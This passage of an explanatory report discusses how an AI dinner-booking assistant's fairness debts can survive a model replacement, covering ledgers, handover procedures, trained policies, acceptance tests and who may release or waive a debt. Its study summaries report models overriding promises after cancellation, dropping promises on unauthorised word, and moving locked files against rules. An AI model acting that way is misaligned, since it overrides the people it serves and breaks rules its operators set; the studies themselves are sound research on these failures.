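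The results for fixed-schema records are probably close to the best case. Goyal and Ray based the schema on the kinds of events in the artificial histories, so almost every fact had a place in it. The models also searched the records differently from how they searched the notes, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy. The study covered only two small models, and neither had to keep a running total.

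### Handing over the balances

These results favour a ledger of debts that keeps the original decisions in a fixed schema, with a program recomputing the balances whenever the model changes. The schema can be the fields listed earlier for recording a dinner. The old model then doesn't have to decide which facts matter, and the new one doesn't have to interpret the old one's wording.

Suppose the assistant's model is replaced after week eight. Ana and Ben have had six Thai dinners and Cleo two pizza dinners, so she is owed 2/3 of a dinner. If a program replays the eight entries under Perpetual PAV, the next booking is pizza. A new model that starts from zero books Thai in weeks nine and ten, and Cleo has to wait until week eleven for pizza. If the old model left only a note that the group "likes Thai and sometimes has pizza", the new model doesn't have enough information to determine which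 booking is right for week nine.

A two-week delay every year or so is a small loss for three friends, but it would be more serious for a service that had built up large debts before the change.

*ESAA-Conversational* (2026) describes a system like this for coding agents from different companies. The agents all add to one append-only log, from which a program generates a list of decisions, a list of tasks, and a handover file for an agent starting without any earlier context. Agents can't edit the generated lists and must add an entry to the log to change a decision, so the lists stay consistent with the log. A similar handover file for the dinners could state each friend's balance, the rule, and the numbers of the entries it came from.

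A fixed schema still loses whatever it has no field for, such as Ben's long journey home. Goyal and Ray therefore suggest keeping an encrypted copy of the full history where privacy rules allow, with limited access and a schedule for deletion. They also checked whether 20 questions could predict a model's score on the other 140. The predictions were wrong by about ten points on average, so this test is accurate enough to stop a badly failed migration but would miss a single wrong balance. With a ledger, the operator can run a stricter check by comparing every balance before and after the change.

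### Should the new model get the old conversation?

An operator could also give the new model the full transcript of the old one's work. Whether this helps may depend on which model is stronger. In Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, one model began a programming task and another finished it, with or without the transcript. The files that the first model had edited stayed in place either way. The table shows how much of the gap in success rate between the weaker and the stronger model each combination made up:

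| Change of model | Pair | With transcript | Without transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker to stronger | Claude | 47% | 64% |
| Weaker to stronger | GPT | 36% | 84% |
| Stronger to weaker | Claude | 50% | 28% |
| Stronger to weaker | GPT | 79% | 53% |

Weaker models benefited from seeing a stronger model's transcript, but stronger models did better without a weaker one's. Most upgrades replace a weaker model with a stronger one, so if the pattern holds outside programming, the new dinner assistant should receive the ledger, which corresponds to the edited files, but not its predecessor's months of reasoning about restaurants.

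### The agent as its durable state

Some designers go further and define an AI agent by what it stores, so that the model becomes a replaceable part. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines an agent as its identity, its memory and its own versioned software. The model, the program that runs it, the computer and the chat service can all change. On this view, the assistant still owes Cleo the dinner after its model is replaced, because it is still the same agent.

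Their procedure for a change has six steps:

1. Stop the old system from taking on new work, and block it from acting.
2. Save its identity, memory, software version and unfinished tasks.
3. Check that the saved data is complete and that the new system can use it.
4. Connect the new model and services.
5. Load the saved data and start new sessions.
6. Run checks, give the new system authority to act, and resume the same tasks.

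Blocking the old system matters because a ledger is easy to copy. If the old and new assistants both ran with a copy showing one dinner owed to Cleo, each could repay it, and Ana and Ben would lose out. *Beyond Memory* (2026) states the principle that "state retention is not authority". In its design, a new version of an agent's state takes effect only after a control program checks it against the exact previous version. An automated search through 2.8 million states of a simplified model found no violations of the rules.

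Zhao and Zhao moved a working agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code. Its identity, memory and the labels of 22 past tasks remained intact. They also ran five supervised round trips between Codex and another system, Muse, and all five succeeded on the first attempt. In a separate trial, they killed the program partway through a task. The task resumed from its saved state, and the system rejected a late reply to the interrupted request. The tasks were short calculations, so these tests show that stored data can survive a change of model but provide little evidence about whether the agent behaves the same afterwards.

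In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same instructions and the same stored memories of having resisted pressure to break rules, then put them under pressure. All three had promised beforehand to follow the rules, and they did so in 93.8%, 94.5% and 97.1% of runs. Two of the three possible swaps between models changed the rate by more than it varied across repeated runs of the same model, though one of these differences was only just statistically significant. So although a complete ledger preserves what Cleo is owed, her chance of getting it may change with the model.

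Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, makes an append-only log the core of the agent and recalculates everything else from it. The system records every reply from a language model and reuses it during a replay, so replaying an example with 671 events and 103 model calls required no new calls. An operator could replay the log after the original model had been shut down, or branch off from week three to see what a different rule would have done.

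*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works and finds more on accumulating and retrieving what agents store than on governing or recovering it. Its definition of stored state includes lists of outstanding commitments, which are similar to debts.

### Can an archived model restore lost balances?

Even if the ledger is gone, the old model may still exist. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but customers may not have access to them. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives that model's retirement date as 5 January 2026. According to The Decoder, the company made an exception to keep Opus 3 available and has no similar commitment for future models. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity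 after a model's shutdown date.

Even if someone could access an archived model, it would rarely contain the balances. If the assistant kept them in its context, they were never in the weights, so the reloaded model would have no record of Cleo. If an operator had trained them into a fine-tuned version, the archive would have to include that version, but Anthropic's commitment mentions only publicly released models and those in significant internal use.

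An archived model is more useful when the log of decisions survives but some of the estimates are missing. Suppose the old model estimated how much each friend would enjoy a restaurant, and nobody saved its scores. The operator could run the archived model again on the same dinners. The new scores might differ from those used for the original bookings, so the operator would have to mark them as reconstructions.

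The strongest reason to keep an old model is to pass on a disposition to its replacement. Chen and colleagues used the old model, with its personal adapter, as a teacher. It assigned a probability to each possible tag for up to 128 films, and a new adapter learned to match those probabilities without seeing the user's tags. Across three upgrades, average accuracy stayed within two points of its earlier level. When the teacher lacked the personal adapter, accuracy ended 11 to 15 points lower than before the upgrade, so the user's preferences must have come from that adapter.

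An operator could similarly show an old assistant hundreds of invented dinner histories with the balances included, record its choices, and train the successor to match them. This also copies mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the new adapters kept more of the old model's wrong answers than adapters retrained on the users' real tags. If the old assistant tended to pass over Cleo when the balances were close, the new one would probably learn to do the same.

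## How can a successor model be bound by inherited debts?

A new model that receives a complete and correct ledger can still book Thai food every week. How easily it can ignore Cleo's debt depends on how much of the decision the operator leaves to it:

| Design | What the model does | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A program applies the balances | Estimates what each person wants | The estimates, and any later balances calculated from them |
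| A trained policy takes the balances as an input | Chooses the option | The choice, especially when the balances are unlike those in training |
| A language model reads the ledger | Reads the balances, applies the rule and chooses | Any of these steps, and the entries too if it can write them |
| The operator fine-tunes the successor on the old record | Imitates past decisions | Everything, including who is owed |

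### A program that applies the balances

The successor has the least room for error when ordinary code does the compensating. The model estimates how much each friend would like each restaurant, and the program applies a fixed rule, such as weighting each vote by 1/(1+s). Replacing the model changes neither the rule nor the counts. Code is also better suited to the job because it avoids the "knowing-doing gap" that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, in which a language model writes out a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when following it.

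Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, built most of a system like this. It learns a small set of shared scoring functions and describes each person as a mixture of them. These personal models rank the possible answers, and an ordinary voting rule picks the winner, so anyone can check how the votes led to the result. To add a person, the operator only has to learn a new mixture, and Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough. The system doesn't record who lost earlier votes, so an operator would have to add a ledger and use it to weight the votes.

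The successor model can still do harm by misjudging what people want, as with the wrong relevance scores for Lotus and Orchid. If it wrongly infers that Cleo now likes Thai food because she stopped complaining, the program credits her with a win at every Thai dinner and records no new debt.

Errors in the same direction add up. In *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences*, Dang, Halpern and colleagues (2026) studied how to share out items when the estimates of their value may be wrong. Suppose three people share 300 items, each person values each item between 0 and 1, and every estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. If they take turns receiving the remaining item with the highest estimated value to them, nobody will value another person's items at more than 21 above their own. No deterministic method can guarantee a gap below 20. In the worst case, all the items look equally good, but one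 person likes their own items a little less than estimated and someone else's a little more.

Random errors do much less damage. If there are many items, and the true values and the errors are random and independent, giving each item to the person with the highest estimated value for it will very probably leave nobody envious. These results do not apply directly to the bookings, because friends share a dinner instead of dividing it. But they suggest that a successor that is consistently wrong about Cleo is more dangerous than one that is often slightly wrong about everybody. Asking her after each dinner whether she got what she wanted would reveal the consistent error.

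### A policy trained on many balances

An operator could instead train the successor to respond to whatever balances it receives. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, developed such a method for machines with several requirements to meet. One example is an agent that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. No fixed weighting of the rewards can teach it to do that, so the method changes the weights as shortfalls build up. Each requirement has a weight λ, which a separate program updates:

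new λ = max(0, λ + η × (amount required − amount received))

Here η sets how quickly the weight λ changes. During training, the policy's reward is the main reward plus λ × (received − required) for each requirement. The policy trains on many values of λ, much as FairQCM trains on memories that never occurred.

In the dinner example, suppose the main reward is the number of satisfied friends and pizza is required in at least 30% of weeks. Pizza then earns more than Thai when λ is above 1. If η is 1, λ rises by 0.3 after each Thai dinner and reaches 1.2 after four, so the policy books pizza in week five. A successor that takes over in week five and inherits λ at 1.2 will also book pizza. The published procedure starts λ at zero, which would lead a successor to book four more Thai dinners before choosing pizza.

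Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that the method meets every requirement in the long run with probability 1, provided that the policy has learned the best response to each λ, the requirements leave some slack, and some other conditions hold. Requirements of 60% and 30% would leave slack, but the friends' exact fair shares, two thirds and one third, leave none.

The guarantee concerns long-run averages, so it does not protect inherited debts. If the operator erases four dinners owed to Cleo, her average over an unlimited number of weeks stays the same. A successor could therefore meet every requirement and never repay what its predecessor owed her.

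Large debts are another weakness of this design. Kumar and Yeoh's agents learned to use exact totals in short runs but not in very long ones, where the totals became large. An operator should therefore test the policy on balances larger than any it expects to hand over.

### A language model that reads the ledger

A language model can consider things that a fixed rule leaves out, such as Ben's long journey home. But it may not act on a balance even when it is given the correct number.

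Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, asked two small Qwen models to archive files without touching any that were locked. Announcements told the models when a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. The researchers took 400 saved situations for each model and varied the text that came just before its next command. The table shows the share of attempts to move or delete a file that broke the rule:

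| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 49% | 40% |
| An accurate table of every lock | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The models also attempted more moves when they had the table, so the total number of violations did not fall.

Outdated notes could lead to more errors. In one test, a note correctly listed a file as unlocked, and an announcement then reported that its lock had changed. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes visible and in 10 with them hidden. A dinner assistant should therefore see only the current balances and should reason before it chooses.

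That reasoning can also go wrong. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B reasoning written for an unlocked file, it moved a locked file in 43 of 114 cases, but it never did so when using its own reasoning. So if the assistant wrongly concludes that Cleo had pizza last week, it may book Thai even though the ledger is correct.

The model should not have to add up the ledger itself. In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*, Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Gemini 3.1 Pro long conversations in which people paid for things on each other's behalf, then asked who owed whom after offsetting debts were cancelled. The best of six memory systems gave the right answer 16% of the time, and the other five never did.

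### Who may release a promise?

An assistant that reads a ledger also has to recognise when a debt has ended, and who had the right to end it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested this with promises in a workplace chat. They say that a person has *standing* over a promise in any of three cases:

- The assistant made the promise to them.
- The person who received the promise named them to decide.
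- The operator's policy lets them release it.

A manager who outranks the person with the promise does not have standing for that reason alone.

In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Later, the assistant receives a cancellation from Alice, a delegate she named, another colleague, her manager or a bot, as a direct message, a hint or a second-hand report. In other episodes, a colleague claims that the task is impossible or revives a request that Alice has cancelled, or nobody cancels. The researchers combined fifteen such cases with two policies, two delays, eight tasks and three wordings to make 1,440 episodes. They report results for the 1,080 that they had not used to develop the prompts.

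An *override* means carrying out a promise after someone with standing has released it. An *unauthorised release* means dropping a promise because of someone without standing, and not checking with the person who is owed. The results without a policy on who may cancel were:

| Model | Overrides | Unauthorised releases | Promises dropped when nobody cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 18% | 8% |
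| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 64% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 28% | 17% |

Llama's 61% mostly reflects forgetting, since it dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them. Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation, then booked the room anyway a few turns later. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two models with the fewest overrides, tended to accept a direct cancellation from anyone. When an ordinary colleague cancelled, they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively. When a colleague revived a request that Alice had cancelled, five of the models went ahead in 67% to 100% of runs, and only GPT-6.1 Sol usually refused.

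One added paragraph about who may cancel a promise reduced unauthorised releases to 21% for Qwen3.8-27B and 1% for GPT-6.1 Sol. It hardly helped with overrides. Qwen3.5-9B still carried out 62% of released promises, and GPT-6 Luna's overrides rose from 21% to 49%.

Wei and colleagues also gave the models a note that correctly named the person owed. This reduced unauthorised releases in most models, but it raised Gemma's overrides from 53% to 74% because the note still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. When the note also recorded the release, Gemma's overrides fell to 32%.

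Finally, the researchers gave the agents tools to keep a ledger of their promises and showed it to them after every message. They left out GPT-6.1 Sol because it had no overrides to reduce:

| Model | Overrides without ledger | Overrides with ledger | False releases recorded, ledger only | False releases recorded, ledger and policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 6% | 67% | 46% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 4% | 84% | 14% |
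| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 24% | 85% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 0% | 77% | 1% |

The ledger nearly eliminated overrides in four of the five models. Llama recorded 97% of the genuine releases but still carried out 24% of the released promises, so it mostly failed to act on releases it had already recorded.

Without a policy, the agents also recorded releases by people who had no right to make them, and then acted on those entries. Gemma's rate of unauthorised releases rose from 11% to 55%, after subtracting the promises it would have dropped anyway. The ledger and policy together worked best. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of cases fully correctly with both, up from 49% with the policy alone. The other four models gained 4 to 10 points, which is within the margin of error.

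Letting the small models reason before acting had a similar effect to using a larger model. Gemma's overrides fell from 53% to 9%, but without a policy it became more likely to drop promises on anyone's word.

The conversations were artificial, only Alice answered the assistant's questions, and no model took over from another. However, the researchers had scripted the promise and the first ledger entry, so each model faced a commitment it had not made, as a successor would. Applying the results to balances is an inference, because a balance usually ends through repayment, and only a waiver by Cleo resembles a release.

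A model can also be replaced partway through a repayment. In an example from *Do Not Restart* (2026), a user has confirmed which invoice to pay before a second model takes over. The second model must not choose another invoice or pay the same one twice, and knowing the current state of the task is not enough to prevent these mistakes. Similarly, if the old assistant has already booked Friday's pizza as repayment, the ledger needs to show the booking as pending, or the successor may repay the debt again on Monday.

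### Fine-tuning on the old record

Fine-tuning a successor on past bookings can teach it to repeat the unfairness. If the old assistant booked twelve Thai dinners in a row, the training examples present Thai as the right answer. The successor would then learn to increase the debt to Cleo, even though those same bookings are the evidence for that debt.

If the operator replaced the old choices with the ones the rule would have made and included the balances in each example, the resulting policy would still need a ledger to supply the balances as input. Past conversations are more useful for teaching a successor what people like, as long as a program handles compensation.

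### An acceptance test

Before a successor takes over, the operator can check whether its choices depend on the balances. The simplest test uses two prompts that differ only in how many times each friend has been satisfied. If Ana, Ben and Cleo have been satisfied 2, 2 and 0 times, the 1/(1+s) rule gives Thai a weight of 2/3 and pizza a weight of 1, so the successor must choose pizza. If none of them has been satisfied yet, the weights are 2 and 1, so it must choose Thai.

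A model that always follows the majority fails when Cleo is behind, and one that always favours Cleo fails when everyone is level. Since only the counts differ, a model that reliably passes must be using them. It may still be using the wrong rule, as two more cases show:

| Wins: Ana, Ben, Cleo | 1/(1+s) rule | Favour whoever has fewest wins | Pizza if Cleo is at least two behind |
|---|---|---|---|
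| 0, 0, 0 | Thai | Thai (tie goes to the majority) | Thai |
| 2, 2, 0 | Pizza | Pizza | Pizza |
| 2, 2, 1 | Thai | Pizza | Thai |
| 4, 4, 2 | Thai | Pizza | Pizza |

All three rules pass the two-prompt test, but only the agreed rule gives the right answer in all four cases. The operator should also swap the names and the cuisines, in case the model has only learned to favor the name Cleo.

Passing one test is weak evidence of how often a model fails. A model that makes the wrong choice 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 independent tests in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% takes 59 passes in a row, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. These figures apply only to cases like the ones tested, so long histories and unusual requests need separate tests.

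The prompts also supply the counts, so the test doesn't check whether the successor can find them or record its own bookings. A fuller test would connect it to a copy of the ledger with every count at zero and let it make nine bookings. With ties going to Thai, the correct order is Thai, Thai, pizza, repeated three times. Cancelling a pizza dinner partway through would show whether the successor is following the balances or just repeating the pattern.

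If a program applies the balances, these tests check the program, so their results still hold when only the model changes. The operator then has to test the new model's estimates of what people want. If a language model makes the choice, the operator has to repeat all the tests after every model update.

### Who is the debtor?

A successor that passes can repay debts, but it did not make the decisions that caused them. One answer to this objection is that the debtor is the institution that deploys the assistant, not either model. The institution chose the model and the rule, and it still exists after the model is gone. Similarly, a shop still owes a customer a refund after the cashier leaves. On this view, Cleo would keep her claim even if the company replaced the assistant with a human booking agent.

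States and firms can also inherit debts. A new government normally inherits the debts the state took on under the old one. When two companies merge, the surviving company is generally liable for the debts of both. But someone who buys only a company's assets often does not take on its debts, though the law makes exceptions. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, its two successor states divided most of the federal assets and debts roughly two to one, in line with their populations.

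A model update is like a change of government, in that the institution stays the same and still owes its debts. If the company running the dinner service sells it, responsibility for the balances in the ledger could depend on the terms of the sale, so the contract should state whether the buyer takes them on. If a large group of friends splits in two, each new group needs a share of the old balances.

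The comparison has limits. A lender can sue a company, but Cleo has no legal claim to pizza unless the terms of service give her one. A company also repays a loan with its own money, whereas the assistant compensates Cleo by giving Ana and Ben fewer Thai dinners, even though the institution is responsible for the debt. The institution could avoid this by compensating Cleo in another way, such as with a voucher for her own pizza.

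Treating the institution as the debtor also helps when an operator copies a model. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) treats the decision to recognise a successor as separate from the facts about how one system descends from another. If two descendants are interchangeable in every respect that a description covers, no criterion based only on that description can pick one as the heir. Suppose an operator turns the dinner assistant into two identical copies, one for lunches and one for dinners. Nothing about the copies determines which one should repay Cleo, so the operator has to decide.

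*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) describes a market for AI services in which all copies of a provider share each duty. Once the responsible copy performs the task, the others no longer owe it. Each copy inherits the original's standing commitment but not the original's account balance. Under a shared duty like this, Cleo could collect her pizza from either assistant, but only once.

An obligation can pass to a successor more easily than the willingness to meet it. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that reassigns an enrolment decision from one physician to another. The second physician takes on the duty, but each physician's intention to keep patients safe is their own and doesn't transfer with it.

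### Wrong valuations and new members

Even if the institution is the debtor, the successor should not necessarily repay every balance it inherits, because the old model may have misjudged what people wanted. Suppose it recorded that Cleo disliked Thai food when she actually enjoyed it. After twelve Thai dinners, the ledger shows her as four dinners short, although she got what she wanted every time. A successor that repaid this debt would make Ana and Ben give up dinners for nothing.

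Binding the successor to the past decisions and the agreed rule is safer than binding it to the old model's estimates. If Cleo confirms that she liked the food, the program can correct her preference and recalculate. According to *StateWise* (2026), recovering from a faulty record involves finding the entry, establishing what is true now, and saving the correction where it applies. Otherwise the same error can affect the next task. The successor's opinion shouldn't be enough to change an old entry, because a model that assumed everyone had been content could erase every debt in the ledger.

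Changes in membership can also create false debts, as Bob's late arrival did in Kumar and Yeoh's example. Suppose that after 30 weeks Ana and Ben have 20 wins each and Cleo has 10, which is exactly fair. Dan then joins and wants Indian food. If the program starts him at zero wins, his vote weighs 1, compared with 2/21 for Thai and 1/11 for pizza, and the group would have Indian food ten weeks in a row. Starting him at 10 wins, the same as Cleo, avoids this.

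Dan's obligations to the others are less clear. If the group already owed Cleo four dinners when he joined, he would also lose out when she was repaid, although he had gained nothing from her losses. The operator could repay her more slowly or in another way, or tell Dan about the debt before he joins. If Cleo leaves the group, future bookings can't repay her, so the institution has to compensate her differently or openly write off the debt.

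### Expiry, discounting and full inheritance

Debts can also become too old to matter. Cleo's tastes may have changed, or she may have forgotten the dinners. Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological research showing that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more readily. This research supports letting Cleo forgive an old debt more strongly than it supports letting the institution cancel one without asking her.

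In a numerical example, the old assistant books twelve Thai dinners in a row, leaving Cleo with a balance of +4 and Ana and Ben with −4 each. A new model then takes over, either immediately or after eight weeks with no dinners. The operator can carry over the full balances, count only dinners from the last eight weeks, or reduce every balance by 10% a week. The operator makes this adjustment once, at the handover. The program then books by Lackner's Perpetual Quota, which uses positive balances as voting weights.

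| What the successor inherits | Cleo's opening balance | Pizza dinners before the next Thai | Dinners still unpaid after these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full balance, no break | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Full balance, after the break | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Last eight weeks only, no break | 2.67 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Last eight weeks only, after the break | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 10% weekly discount, no break | 2.39 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 10% weekly discount, after the break | 1.03 | 2 | 2.67 |

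Six pizza dinners repay a debt of four because Cleo's fair share keeps growing by a third of a dinner each week.

If service is not interrupted, expiry and discounting lead to the same bookings. After eight weeks without dinners, expiry has erased the debt and discounting has cut it by more than half. Under either rule, an institution could therefore reduce what it owes by postponing the launch of the new model, although Cleo's situation would not have changed. Pausing expiry and discounting while the service is unavailable would remove this reward for delay.

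Full inheritance avoids this problem, but six pizza dinners in a row are hard on Ana and Ben, so the operator can spread out the repayment. If pizza and Thai alternate, Cleo's balance falls by a third of a dinner every two weeks, and the debt is gone after 24 weeks.

For a small group with stable membership, full inheritance with gradual repayment seems the best default. Expiry makes more sense when nobody can check the old entries, or when most of the people who benefited have left. The operator should apply the same rule to positive and negative balances. If only Cleo's credit expired, Ana and Ben would still have −4 each, and the ledger would no longer match any real series of dinners.

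### Who may correct, waive or cancel an entry

Wei and colleagues' idea of standing can be extended to a ledger of debts, but correcting a mistake, giving up a claim and cancelling a debt need different permissions:

| Change | Who may make it | What should happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a fact | Anyone may offer evidence, and the operator adds the correction | Check the evidence and tell everyone whose balance would change |
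| Waive a debt | The person owed, or someone they have named | Confirm directly with that person if the request came second-hand |
| Cancel a debt | Nobody case by case, only a general rule such as expiry | Publish the rule before the debt arises |
| Mark a debt as repaid | The program | Confirm that the dinner took place |

In Wei and colleagues' scheme, anyone can make a factual claim, such as that a restaurant was closed, because anyone may know it. The assistant should check the claim before acting on it. For example, if Ben reports that Cleo no longer minds about the pizza, the assistant should ask Cleo.

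The definition of standing also covers anyone whom the operator's policy authorises. That works for a workplace assistant, but if the operator's institution is the debtor, it could write a policy that lets it cancel its own debts. Requiring a general rule, published in advance, makes this harder. The successor model should not be able to waive or cancel anything, since a single mistaken entry could end a debt without anyone noticing.

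The size of the credit needed to waive a debt depends on the rule the program uses to book dinners. Suppose the program uses the 1/(1+s) rule, and Cleo waives the four dinners she is owed after twelve Thai ones. Ana and Ben have 12 wins each, and Cleo has none. If the program credits her with four wins, it will still book two pizza dinners in a row before the next Thai one. It has to credit her with six, because under this rule she is level with Ana and Ben when she has half as many wins as they do.
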